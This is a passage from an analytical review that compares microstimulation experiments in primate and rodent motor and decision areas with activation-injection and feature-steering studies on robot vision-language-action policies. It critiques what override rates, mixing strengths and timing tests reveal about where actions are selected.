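Strick (2002), in *Stimulating research on motor cortex*, objected that the high stimulation intensities make the map harder to interpret. Strick also asked whether electrical stimulation can reveal what cortex does at all, and suggested that the current might work partly through neurons in the spinal cord.

Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) replied in a letter that October. They noted that similar currents and durations had worked well elsewhere. For example, stimulating the frontal eye fields influences which target a monkey selects. They agreed that the current probably recruits spinal neurons and many other parts of the motor network. In their view, this spread isn't an artefact, because a patch of cortex also acts through its connections in ordinary movement.

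This defence of the method is fair, but it makes the results harder to use for locating anything. If the evoked movement depends on the whole network, the experiment can't show which part of the network determined that the mouth should open. Graziano and colleagues themselves stressed that nobody can study the function of one small piece of a network in isolation.

Griffin and colleagues (2011) found that high-frequency stimulation replaces a site's natural output instead of adding to it, which they called hijacking. Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, explains that only the stimulation pulses then drive activity at the stimulated point, so signals about the limb's position can't change it. The silence that Yun and colleagues recorded after each pulse may be part of the mechanism, since another pulse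 could still make the neurons fire during it. At 200 pulses per second, a new pulse arrives every 5 milliseconds, so the neurons might respond to little other than the pulses.

A long stimulation train hijacks the site it stimulates, so the site no longer passes on its inputs. This makes the train more like activation injection than like adding a vector to the residual stream.

### A fixed pattern of muscles

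Capaday tested whether long trains spread further than short ones by stimulating the motor cortex of anaesthetised cats and recording from 8 to 12 forelimb muscles. Each evoked pattern is a vector with one number per muscle. After subtracting each vector's mean, Capaday compared two patterns *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{\mathbf{m}_a \cdot \mathbf{m}_b}{|\mathbf{m}_a|\,|\mathbf{m}_b|}$$

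An *r* of 1 means that the two patterns have the same shape, even if one is stronger overall. Trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds at the same point gave patterns with an average *r* of 0.88. Capaday also made neurons at four points fire in bursts by applying a drug that blocks inhibition. The resulting patterns matched the ones from current, with an average *r* of 0.90.

If longer trains had spread to new parts of the cortex, they should have activated new muscles, but they didn't. This resolves the worry about duration, at least for cats and currents up to 70 µA. Strick's worry about intensity remains, because raising the current did activate more muscles, and Graziano and colleagues often used 100 µA.

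Capaday then varied the starting position of the paw, using 800-millisecond trains. The paw ended up in nearly the same place each time, as in the monkeys, and the muscle pattern hardly changed (average *r* of 0.92). But the paths were often crooked, with reversals of direction. When the paw started above its final position, it first fell under its own weight. The movement looked natural only when the limb started out hanging straight down. Capaday concludes that a point in motor cortex produces a fixed pattern of muscle activity, and that the limb settles wherever the muscles and gravity balance.

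An invented elbow, with gravity left out, shows how a fixed command can send a limb to one posture from any direction. Treat the two opposing muscles as springs. The current gives the muscle that bends the elbow a stiffness of 3 and pulls the joint towards 40°. It gives the muscle that straightens it a stiffness of 1 and pulls the joint towards 140°. The joint rests at the angle θ where the two pulls are equal:

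$$3(\theta - 40) = 1(140 - \theta), \qquad \theta = 65$$

The same command bends an elbow that starts at 120° and straightens one that starts at 45°, and both end at 65°. No part of the controller has compared the arm's position with a goal.

The monkey recordings don't fit this simple picture, because the current activated different muscles depending on the angle of the elbow. Capaday never saw such a switch and attributes it to reflexes in the spinal cord. For example, stretching the triceps inhibits the neurons that drive the biceps. The cat experiments could not test this explanation, because under ketamine the cats lacked the sustained stretch reflexes it requires. If Capaday is right, the spinal cord, rather than the stimulated site, was adapting the command to the arm's position.

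### Whether the evoked movements are natural

Stimulation might produce movements that the animal never makes on its own. Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues tested this in two macaques in *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* (2014). A muscle synergy is a group of muscles that act together in fixed proportions. For each site, the team identified the synergy that current evoked most strongly. They then recorded 94 neurons at the same electrodes while the monkeys reached for, grasped and carried objects, and identified the synergy that each neuron's firing followed most closely. This synergy matched the one evoked at the neuron's site more often than chance would predict.

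So the current seems to drive muscle groups that nearby neurons also help control in voluntary movement. Overduin and colleagues add that the synergies may be organised outside the cortex. In people, strokes that damage the cortex appear to leave some or most synergies intact, which suggests that the brain holds them at a lower level and the cortex determines how strongly to recruit each one.

The most recent rodent evidence comes from St-Arnault, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements*. They stimulated 501 sites in eight anaesthetised rats with 500-millisecond trains, and 227 of those sites moved the hindlimb. Besides single-joint movements, they found two multi-joint movements. In one, the limb lifted forwards, and in the other, it rose and then moved slightly back. They evoked these two movements from separate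 subregions of the cortex.

The team then stimulated five other rats as they walked on a treadmill. They timed 40-millisecond trains to the activity of an ankle muscle, so that each train arrived at the same phase of a step. Stimulating one subregion shifted the limb's path forwards, and stimulating the other shifted it backwards. Because the rats were awake and already stepping, this is better evidence that the subregions contribute to walking than the long trains alone. However, the experiment concerns how a step unfolds, and the rats had no alternatives to choose between.

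Graziano (2016) bases the case for the "action map" on confirmation from other techniques. *Forelimb movements evoked by optogenetic stimulation of the macaque motor cortex* reports that stimulating motor cortex with light can also activate forelimb muscles. With five-pulse trains, muscle activity began about 14 milliseconds after the light and about 13 milliseconds after electric current. Stimulation this brief can't test whether the arm goes to a final posture. The evoked movements are probably not just artefacts of electricity, but this doesn't show where the brain chooses between them.

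### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues began their six-policy injection study with a similar question about what a command contains. They wanted to know whether a VLA acts on the object it has been told to find or replays a path to where that object sat during training. Ordinary episodes can't distinguish the two, because the object is in its usual place. They therefore injected activations from a donor task while the policy faced a different one. They reasoned that a policy with a general concept of the task should apply it to the objects in front of it, while a policy replaying coordinates should follow the donor's path.

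For π0.5 they used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and overwrote activations in the action expert's last two layers, 16 and 17. The arm followed the donor in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the recipient's task in 2.6%. Most of these episodes (1,614) came from LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that all take place in the same scene. There, going to the donor's coordinates and going to the donor's object are usually the same, so a high override rate doesn't show which of the two the arm was doing.

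**A result close to 100% was almost guaranteed.** Everything the cameras and instruction contribute to the expert's corrections must pass through its last layer, whose values the experimenters overwrote. Write ε for the random numbers that the expert starts from and *V* for the sum of its ten corrections. The donor's action was

$$a_{\text{donor}} = \varepsilon_{\text{donor}} + V_{\text{donor}}$$

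Normally the corrections depend on the random numbers as well as on the scene. With the last layers overwritten, they are simply the donor's corrections again:

$$a_{\text{injected}} = \varepsilon_{\text{recipient}} + V_{\text{donor}} = a_{\text{donor}} + (\varepsilon_{\text{recipient}} - \varepsilon_{\text{donor}})$$

The last expression doesn't depend on the recipient's cameras or instruction. Grant and colleagues give this formula and confirm that when they also reused the donor's random numbers in simulation, the policy produced exactly the donor's action. With fresh random numbers, two test runs missed the donor's action by 2.18 and 3.73, although that action's size was only 1.03. The main simulated experiments contain this error. The arm still mostly counts as following the donor because the override rate compares directions over a whole episode.

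The 99.6% is good evidence that the injection worked but weak evidence about how π0.5 selects actions, because any network would repeat an earlier output if an experimenter restored the values from which it computes that output. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that the arm followed the donor in 54 of 54 episodes whether the experimenters fine-tuned π0.5 on 168 demonstrations or 1,693.

The OpenVLA-OFT results show that the override rate doesn't reveal which layer selects the action. For each pair of tasks, the experimenters injected activations at the first layer, at three intermediate layers, at the last layer, and at all layers together, in separate episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, the override rate was 100% in every condition, so it didn't distinguish one layer from another.

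### How the override rate counts

The other models gave more varied results, and for them the method of counting matters a great deal. The main override rate is

$$\text{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \,\big|\, |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

As before, Δ is positive when the injected action is closer to the donor's. The condition after the vertical bar excludes near-ties, and the second rate in the table includes them.

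| Model | Main override rate | Rate with near-ties included | Recipient task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% (52.8% by hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 0.0% | not given | 70.0% |

When X-VLA's movement clearly resembled one of the two tasks, it followed the donor 99.8% of the time, a higher rate than π0.5's. But 60% of its steps were near-ties, so its movement clearly resembled the donor's in only about 40% of all steps (0.4 × 99.8%). The rate with near-ties included is also about 40%, which suggests that hardly any of the near-ties leaned towards the donor.

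For GR00T N1.5, the rate depends on how movement is measured. It is 57.0% for the full action, which includes the hand's direction of travel, its rotation and the gripper. For the hand's velocity alone, measured in the 180 episodes with saved trajectories, it is 6.7%. By velocity, the hand nearly always moved at least as much like the recipient task as like the donor task, yet GR00T never completed the recipient task. The injection seems to have disrupted GR00T's behaviour more than it redirected it.

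Even the unbroken rate is hard to interpret near 50%, because a movement unrelated to either task will resemble the donor more about half the time. On π0.5, a random vector of the same size as the injected one scored about 50%. The rates on SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T (57.0%) are close to that level, and both are averages of very different results. GR00T's rate was 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal but 33.3% on longer tasks. SmolVLA's was 78.6% when the experimenters injected into the action expert and 25.6% when they used the vision-language model instead.

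Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to the alternating attention in its expert. That may be right, but SmolVLA also received a weaker intervention. As with zeroing, the experimenters could replace only what the MLP adds, so the rest of the recipient's residual stream passed through untouched. That difference alone should lower the override rate.

Comparing directions step by step can also miss whether the arm follows the donor's path. Grant and colleagues checked this on π0.5 with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two paths in time to find how closely their shapes match. The injected path was closer to the donor's than to the recipient's in 90.7% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. On longer tasks, this was true in only 45.8% of the 24 episodes, while the step-by-step measure gave 95.8%. The researchers attribute the low figure to injected episodes that ended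 early, which made their paths look more like the shorter recipient paths.

A more serious problem is that the override rate on LIBERO-Goal fell only from 100% to 87% when they shuffled the order of the donor's steps. A shuffled recording no longer replays the movement, since it may close the gripper before the hand has reached anything. The override rate evidently reflects the donor's general direction of travel more than the sequence of the movement.

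ACT, the policy without language, was supposed to be a control, but the injection did nothing to its actions, which were identical to the last bit with and without it. Its override rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that a policy without language resists injection. The 70% in the table is ACT's ordinary success rate on the same ten episodes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that ACT provides no cross-task evidence.

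### The displaced object

The experiment on a real robot arm avoids most of these problems because the experimenters judged each trial by which task the arm performed. They fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and chose two for injection: putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. They reused the donor's random numbers because fresh ones had weakened the override.

With injected activations from the block task and an instruction to move the toy, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. With activations from the toy task and an instruction to stack the blocks, it began by reaching for the toy in all 26 trials and put it in the bowl in 18. In the other eight, the gripper failed to grasp the toy. In 49 trials without injection, the arm never performed the task it wasn't instructed to do.

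The experimenters then moved the donor's object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. The arm did reach the displaced object when given the donor's instruction without injection.

Grant and colleagues call what they injected a "coordinate-bound motor program", a computation that replays a task's path to fixed positions in the workspace regardless of the current scene. They think it explains why VLAs often fail when an object moves a few centimetres.

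The displaced-object test doesn't show that π0.5 normally works this way. A version of the toy policy could track objects perfectly by finding each block with a camera and passing its position to the relay. If we record the relay while the block is at 30 cm, move the block to 42 cm and replay the recording, the arm goes to 30 cm and closes on nothing, because the relay never receives the new position. A policy that stores fixed paths and a policy that works out positions afresh would therefore both fail the test. The trials without injection favour the second kind, at least for this arm and these distances.

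Tests without any injection give better evidence of coordinate-bound behaviour. On a benchmark that moves the objects, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one LIBERO task, it failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive block but succeeded on 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring blocks. These results suggest that π0.5 depends heavily on where objects are, but they don't identify which part of the model is responsible.

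Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the injected activity might represent positions relative to the scene, which happened to line up with positions in the workspace. They suggest shifting the whole simulated world rigidly to tell the two apart, but did not run this test. Overwriting the last two layers would not separate the hypotheses, because the policy would issue the donor's commands under either one. Injecting at an earlier layer would be more informative, because later layers could still attend to images of the shifted scene. The hand should then move with the plate if the injected activity represented "just left of the plate", or go to the original spot if it represented a place in the workspace.

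Even describing the result as "absolute" requires another test. In simulation, π0.5's commands are displacements of the hand, not positions, so replaying them from a start 8 cm further left should leave the hand about 8 cm left of where the donor's ended. Graziano and colleagues started their monkeys' hands in different places and found that they converged, so they could conclude that the current specified a posture and not a direction. Grant and colleagues report no such test with injection.

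### Whether the disturbed part chooses

Both experiments show what the downstream machinery does with a given command. That machinery includes the spinal cord, the muscles and the rest of the motor network in the monkeys, and is a small final computation and the arm in π0.5. A purely permissive role is unlikely, because the same current produced different postures at different sites and π0.5's movements depended on which task the activations came from. But a relay that only passes on a choice made elsewhere would produce both results too.

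Two details of the monkey experiment fit a relay better than a site where actions compete. Stimulation still produced hand-to-mouth movements under anaesthesia, when the monkey was presumably not deciding to eat. And when the current stopped, awake monkeys went back to reaching for the fruit, much as the toy policy's arm turned back after a temporary injection at the relay. The monkeys may have kept their choice somewhere the current didn't reach. But they could also have seen the fruit and chosen it again, so this evidence is only suggestive.

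The intervention itself can account for the rigidity of the evoked movements. The monkey's hand pressed against an obstacle and the robot's gripper closed on air, but hijacking cuts a stimulated site off from its inputs, and injection at the last layers cuts the motor commands off from the cameras. The failure to adjust is therefore weak evidence about how flexibly the same part works without intervention.

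The alternatives may also have kept competing elsewhere in the policy during the injection. While the experimenters overwrote layers 16 and 17, the vision-language model and the expert's first 16 layers continued to process the recipient's scene and instruction. They may have selected the recipient's object at every step before the injection overwrote the result.

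## Biasing a choice instead of forcing it: strength and timing

A weak disturbance adds to the system's own selection instead of overwriting the result. If the alternatives are nearly equal when the disturbance arrives, it can decide between them, and its effect depends on where it enters the system.

If an experimenter adds 2 cm to the toy policy's relay, the arm lands 2 cm past its block, however strongly the evidence favoured that block. Suppose the experimenter instead adds 0.1 to the selector's 30 cm unit before the competition. With evidence of (0.7, 0.3), nothing changes, because 0.7 still beats 0.4. With evidence of (0.52, 0.48), the 30 cm unit wins by 0.58 to 0.52, and the arm makes a normal movement to the 30 cm block. A push at or before the competition should therefore change how often each block wins, mainly in close decisions, without changing the movements themselves, while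 a later push should shift every movement by about the same amount.

This still doesn't distinguish the evidence from the selector, since a small push to either can change which action wins. In monkeys, decision times have helped tell the two apart.

### Measuring a push in units of evidence

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots and decides which of two opposite directions they are moving in. The percentage of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. The monkey answers with a quick eye movement (a saccade) to one of two targets. In the middle temporal area (MT), a part of visual cortex, each neuron responds best to one direction of motion, and its neighbours prefer similar directions. An electrode there can therefore excite a cluster of neurons that favours one of the two answers. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) reported in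 *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* that such stimulation biases the monkey's judgement towards the cluster's preferred direction.

Plotting the share of choices for that direction against coherence gives an S-shaped choice curve, and stimulation slides the curve sideways. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, describe the curve with

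$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Q}}, \qquad Q = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 I$$

*P* is the probability of choosing the favoured target. *C* is the motion coherence, which is negative for motion away from that target, and *I* is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 otherwise. Stimulation adds β₂ to *Q*, as would increasing the coherence by β₂/β₁, so this ratio is the stimulation's equivalent evidence.

Suppose that β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.1 per percentage point of coherence and β₂ = 1. The equivalent evidence is then 1/0.1, or 10% coherence. When the dots have no overall direction, stimulation raises the probability of the favoured choice from 50% to 73%. When 40% of the dots move in the favoured direction, it raises that probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Stimulation adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, but an experimenter who tested only easy decisions would need many trials to detect the effect.

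Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) applied this method to MT in two monkeys that could answer whenever they were ready. They stimulated on a random half of the trials, from the start of the motion until the eyes moved. At 15 of 20 sites, stimulation made the monkeys choose the preferred direction significantly more often. Across these sites, stimulation was equivalent to 13.7% coherence in one monkey and 27.7% in the other.

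The monkeys still chose the opposite direction on about a third of stimulated trials, but the current slowed those choices by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other. It sped up choices of the preferred direction by almost 40 milliseconds in both. The current therefore affected the decision even on trials where it didn't change the answer. If it had determined the choice on some trials and done nothing on the others, the choice curve would also have shifted, but the opposite choices should have taken as long as usual.

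Ditterich and colleagues conclude that the brain accumulates the difference in activity between the neurons for the two directions until it reaches a threshold. Other work suggests that the rest of the brain responds to the stimulation much as it does to real motion. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment in which monkeys could take a small, certain reward instead of answering. Weak MT stimulation shifted their choices without lowering their overall confidence, as if the experimenters had changed the motion and added a little noise.

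The method also works for choices between more complex images. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, 2025) stimulated inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to complex objects, while two macaques matched images that varied gradually between two extremes. They first used a neural network whose units were arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex to predict how far stimulating each site would shift the choice curve. The predictions correlated with the monkeys' shifts (*r* = 0.53), but the network tended to overestimate them. Predicting the size of a bias in advance is a stricter test than finding one afterwards, and it should be easier in a neural policy, where the experimenter knows every weight.

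### Evidence or its running total

MT supplies evidence about motion, so shifting the choice curve by stimulating it doesn't show where the alternatives compete. Hanks and colleagues studied a later stage, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of parietal cortex. Many LIP neurons fire when a target is in one region of space and when the monkey intends to look there. During the dot task, their firing rises as evidence builds up for that target and reaches about the same level just before the saccade, regardless of how strong the motion is.

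The team stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys at 10 to 20 µA, on a random half of the trials. At each site, they placed one of the two targets where the neurons at the electrode responded, and always showed the dots somewhere else. Stimulation made the monkeys choose the neurons' target more often at 17 of the 24 sites, and slowed choices of the other target at 23. The effect on choices was equivalent to adding only 2.1% motion coherence in one monkey and 1.0% in the other.

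A control experiment suggests that the current affected the decision and not the eye movement. On some trials the monkeys saw a single target and looked at it after a go signal. Stimulation never evoked a saccade on these trials, and it changed the reaction time by less than 2 milliseconds on average. The slowing in the main task therefore seems to require a second, competing target.

In MT, the shifts that stimulation caused in choices and reaction times corresponded to similar amounts of added motion. In LIP, the same current affected reaction times more than choices. In the first monkey, the effect on choices was equivalent to 2.1% coherence, while the effects on reaction time were equivalent to 4.3% for the neurons' target and 7.7% for the other, so no single amount of added motion could produce all three.

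Hanks and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence and commits to a choice when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. Stimulation could add to each new piece of evidence or to the total. Suppose, ignoring the noise, that the total has to reach 30 and the motion adds 1 per step, so the decision takes 30 steps. Stimulation that adds another 0.5 per step shortens the decision to 20 steps and contributes 10 of the 30. Stimulation that instead adds a fixed 5 to the total shortens it to 25 steps, and contributes the same 5 however long the decision takes.

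In the model fitted to the first monkey's data, MT stimulation acted like extra evidence at each step, equivalent to 9.3% coherence. LIP stimulation acted like a constant shift of 16.9% of the distance to the bound. A rough check with firing rates gives a similar figure. LIP neurons in this monkey rose from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision, so an extra 5 spikes per second would cover 5/27, or 18.5%, of the distance. The team chose 5 because MT stimulation seemed to produce roughly that change, but they acknowledge that the current is unlikely to affect both areas equally.

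**The size of a bias doesn't reliably show how close a part is to the decision.** Stimulating MT increased choices of the favoured target by 13.1 percentage points. Stimulating LIP, which comes later in the chain from seeing to acting, increased them by only 3.5 points, even though the current was at least twice as strong. Later processing can amplify the effect of a small change at an early stage, and the same could happen in a policy whose later layers build on earlier ones.

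These results are good evidence that LIP activity can influence a decision. But the decision may not need LIP, since *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites work in which silencing LIP had no effect on motion discrimination.

### Averaging and winner-take-all

A task with two targets can't show whether the brain has blended two signals, because the monkey has no way to report anything in between. Nichols and Newsome (2002) removed this restriction in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*. Their monkeys watched dots for one second and then made a saccade in whatever direction the dots had seemed to move. On some trials, the experimenters stimulated a cluster of MT neurons that preferred a different direction.

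The monkeys reported a direction between the two over a wide range of angles separating them, but when the two directions were nearly opposite, they reported one of the two.

In vector averaging, each signal is an arrow, and the answer points along their sum. Two equally strong arrows at 0° and 90° give 45°. If the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, the sum follows the stronger one, or vanishes if they are equal, so an averaging system looks like a winner-take-all system. A better test uses directions that are far apart but not opposite. Equally strong arrows at 0° and 160° would average to 80°, so answers near 0° or 160° would indicate winner-take-all competition.

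The toy policy suggested that an intermediate response means the disturbance acted after the competition. Nichols and Newsome's result weakens that rule. In the two-target task, MT stimulation biases a later choice, but the same kind of stimulation produces averaged responses when the monkey can answer freely. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* examines whether one recurrent network could account for both tasks. If it can, an intermediate response may mean only that nothing forced a choice between those alternatives. An experimenter who sees a robot arm reach between two blocks should therefore check whether the undisturbed policy has to choose one block over the other in that scene.

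### When a push still matters

A disturbance can come too early, so its effect fades before the decision, or too late, after the system has committed. The period in which it affects the choice gives some indication of when the disturbed part contributes.

Churchland and Shenoy (2007), in *Delay of movement caused by disruption of cortical preparatory activity*, trained monkeys to look at a target, wait for a go signal and then reach. During the wait, they stimulated premotor cortex with currents too weak to evoke a movement. The reaches started later but were otherwise almost normal. The delay occurred mainly when the current arrived around the time of the go signal. Earlier stimulation had little effect, presumably because the monkey had time to restore its preparation.

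This is good evidence that premotor activity matters for preparing a reach, and that it contributes most just before the movement. It is weaker evidence about selection, because the monkey already knew where to reach and had no alternative to consider.

In *Microstimulation of dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex delays the volitional commitment to an action choice*, Thura and Cisek (2020) gave monkeys a real choice. Tokens jumped one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets, and the monkey had to guess which target would end up with more. The evidence changed with every jump, and the monkey could commit whenever it liked. Brief, weak stimulation of premotor cortex or M1 delayed the commitment, but only when it arrived shortly before the monkey would have committed. Stimulation after the monkey had decided did not delay the start of the movement.

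The narrow window makes it unlikely that the current just slowed the arm. But a delay is weaker evidence of selection than a bias towards one target, because disrupting a part that only holds information for the competition could also delay the choice. The most convincing evidence would come from combining the two methods and finding that a push favours the site's own target only before commitment.

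### Raising the strength of an injection

Grant and colleagues varied the strength of injection in π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. In the last two layers of the action expert, they replaced the live activations with a mixture:

$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{donor}}$$

They ran seven pairs of tasks, with five episodes per pair at each strength, and kept the recipient's instruction. They classified each episode with the same cosine comparison and 0.05 margin as in the main experiments.

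| Strength α | Episodes following the donor | Recipient task completed | Mean cosine with donor | Mean cosine with recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 0.360 | 0.904 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 0.475 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 0.705 | 0.312 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 0.604 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 0.551 | 0.147 |

The count of donor-like episodes looks like a switch, with almost all of the change between a quarter and half strength. Grant and colleagues nevertheless call the effect graded, because they reason that a switch would flip the behaviour only at full strength. That rules out only one unusual kind of switch. The toy selector flipped at α = 0.4, and a selector with a threshold between a quarter and a half would fit these counts very well.

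Simple averaging could also produce a jump in the counts. If the recipient's command points east and the donor's points north, and both are equally strong, their mixture points 18° north of east at α = 0.25, 45° at 0.5, and 72° at 0.75. The hand's direction changes smoothly, but the classification jumps from recipient to donor as α passes 0.5, because it depends only on which command's direction is closer to the hand's.

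Neither account explains all the results. In the averaging example, an even mixture produces a tie, but 34 of the 35 episodes at that strength went to the donor. This is possibly because the live half of the mixture responds to the camera images, while the donor half is a fixed recording. Once the arm has drifted off the recipient's path, the live half may no longer pull it back consistently.

At quarter strength, the policy completed its own task in 19 of 35 episodes, down from 34, and followed the donor in four. In at least 12 episodes, it did neither. So the weak injection often disrupted the movement without changing its goal, whereas weak stimulation in LIP changed the monkeys' choices and left their eye movements intact.

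Similarity to the donor was also greatest at half strength, not full strength. This may be because Grant and colleagues again did not match the random numbers. At half strength, the expert's live activations may still correct for some of the recipient's random starting values.

The injection site is so close to the output that the donor's and recipient's plans have little opportunity to compete after they are mixed, which limits what any of these patterns can show about selection. The plans can still interact through the expert's remaining corrections and the next camera images, but the same experiment at an earlier layer would be a much better test.

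There are broadly three patterns to look for as the strength rises.

| Pattern | What the arm does | What it suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Reaches to places between the two objects | The push enters after the competition | Nothing may have forced a choice between these alternatives |
| Switch | Makes a normal reach to one object or the other, with the proportions changing | The alternatives compete at the disturbed stage or later | A two-way classification can make blended movements look like a switch |
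| Break | Fails to reach either object | The controller depends on the disturbed activity | The failure may have nothing to do with selection |

Grant and colleagues' results seem to show a break at low strength and redirection at higher strength. Determining whether that redirection is a switch or a blend would require knowing where the hand is when the gripper closes in each episode, preferably in a scene with nothing at the midpoint between the two objects.

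### Steering a policy with smaller edits

Other researchers have steered VLAs with smaller changes, some of which affected how the robot moved instead of what it chose. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (Häon and colleagues, 2025) held chosen neurons at fixed values in two VLAs and changed the robot's speed and how high it lifted objects. Such effects show that a neuron influences movement, but they don't show that it influences selection, because a robot can reach more slowly for the same cup.

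Two studies from 2026 changed which object π0.5 chose. One of them, *Sparse autoencoders reveal interpretable and steerable features in VLA models* by Swann and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a vector of activations as a sum of a few of the thousands of features it has learned. Adjusting individual features steered the choice of object when the instruction was empty.

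Buurmeijer and colleagues, in *Observing and controlling features in vision-language-action models*, combined a linear readout of the policy's state with a controller that makes the smallest change needed to alter that readout. In the simplest case, the readout is *w·h* + *b* and the experimenter wants it to equal *c*. The smallest change to the activations *h* is then

$$\delta = \frac{c - (w\cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

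The change is larger when the readout is further from its target. This is useful for testing selection because the size of the change depends on the policy's current state. If the readout reflects the choice, close decisions should need smaller changes than easy ones.

Grant and colleagues tested selection more directly by replacing the instruction with function words of the same length, in LIBERO-Goal scenes that allow several tasks. π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 when it had the true instruction. Adding a single direction to the instruction tokens at an early layer of the vision-language model raised the number of completions from 12 to 113. A random direction of the same size resulted in 6 completions, and a direction taken from another task resulted in 2.

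This is probably the closest the study comes to stimulating MT when the dots have no overall direction. The edit supplied information about the goal, and the rest of the policy produced a working movement. But the edit faced no competing instruction, so the experiment did not test a choice between alternatives. Success in 113 episodes also does not show how much evidence the edit was equivalent to. Measuring that would require applying the same edit while a real instruction favoured another object, and varying how clearly the instruction favoured it.

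The form of the edit also mattered. In SmolVLA, a single direction averaged over all the instruction positions failed at every strength tested, but adding a separate vector at each position succeeded in 26 of 50 episodes. An edit that fails at every strength may therefore be using the wrong direction, even if the layer does influence the choice.

Suppressing existing features had less specific effects. Multiplying features in π0.5's action expert by −3 lowered its success rate by 84 percentage points, while the same treatment lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by only 6. Multiplication can't activate an inactive feature, so it is a poor way to insert the alternative goal. The large drop in π0.5 occurred because the intervention broke the policy, so it is weak evidence of how the policy selects actions.

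Blending can also produce an effect outside the three patterns. Li (2026), in *VLAs are confined yet capable of generalizing to novel tasks*, interpolated between the text representations of two tasks in π0, a predecessor of π0.5. According to Grant and colleagues, the policy chained the two behaviours into a new task. An experimenter who looked only at the first object the arm reached could mistake such a sequence for a switch.

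### Timing tests for policies

Grant and colleagues limited some interventions to part of an episode. In GR00T N1.5, they removed features found by sparse autoencoders, on tasks that the policy otherwise always completed. Removing the features throughout the episode lowered success to 69.5%. Removing them only in the early part lowered it almost as much, to 70.3%, while removing them only in the middle or late part lowered it to about 86%.

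This would fit a policy that selects its action early and then carries it out. But an early mistake also has more time to grow, and the arm has further to travel. The results only measure success, so they don't show whether the arm went for a different object or just missed the right one.

The other policies had different sensitive periods. In OpenVLA-OFT, null injection on long tasks reduced success to zero in both the early and middle windows, and only two of nine tasks still succeeded when it was applied in the late window. π0.5 was most sensitive to steered features while carrying an object, presumably after it had chosen what to pick up. A sensitive period can therefore reflect the difficulty of the movement as much as the moment of choice.

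A closer counterpart of Thura and Cisek's experiment would limit a cross-task injection to the steps before the policy commits to a choice. Nobody appears to have done this in a VLA. The experimenter would first have to find when the policy commits, for example by changing the instruction at different steps and noting when the arm stops responding to the change. Grant and colleagues list mid-episode instruction changes among their methods, so the tools exist. The experimenter would then inject the donor's activations for a few steps before that point, and for the same number of steps after it, in scenes where both objects are within reach.

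Action chunks limit how finely an experimenter can time such an injection. If the robot carries out all 50 actions of a chunk before π0.5 receives a new observation, the policy may select an object within a single forward pass. The experimenter could then inject during only the first few or last few of the expert's ten corrections in that pass. If an early injection changes which object is chosen and a late one changes only the path, the expert probably selects the target during the early corrections.

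No one seems to have measured a full choice curve for a VLA either. One could mix the vectors for "red" and "blue" in the instruction in different proportions, start the arm midway between a red block and a blue one, and repeat each mixture with many sets of random numbers. Adding a fixed push on half of the runs would show whether the curve shifts, and how large a change in the mixture would produce the same shift. As in the MT experiment, the runs in which the push fails would also be informative. If the arm still goes to the other block but takes longer to turn towards it, the push was competing with the policy's own evidence.

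## Checking what else the disturbance changed

In a densely connected system, suddenly disturbing one part can also stop other parts from doing their own jobs, so a resulting change in behaviour may not reflect the job of the disturbed part. Otchy and colleagues, who distinguished instructive from permissive circuits, tested this by temporarily disturbing two brain areas that animals can lose permanently without losing a learned skill.

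### A skill that survives a lesion but not a drug

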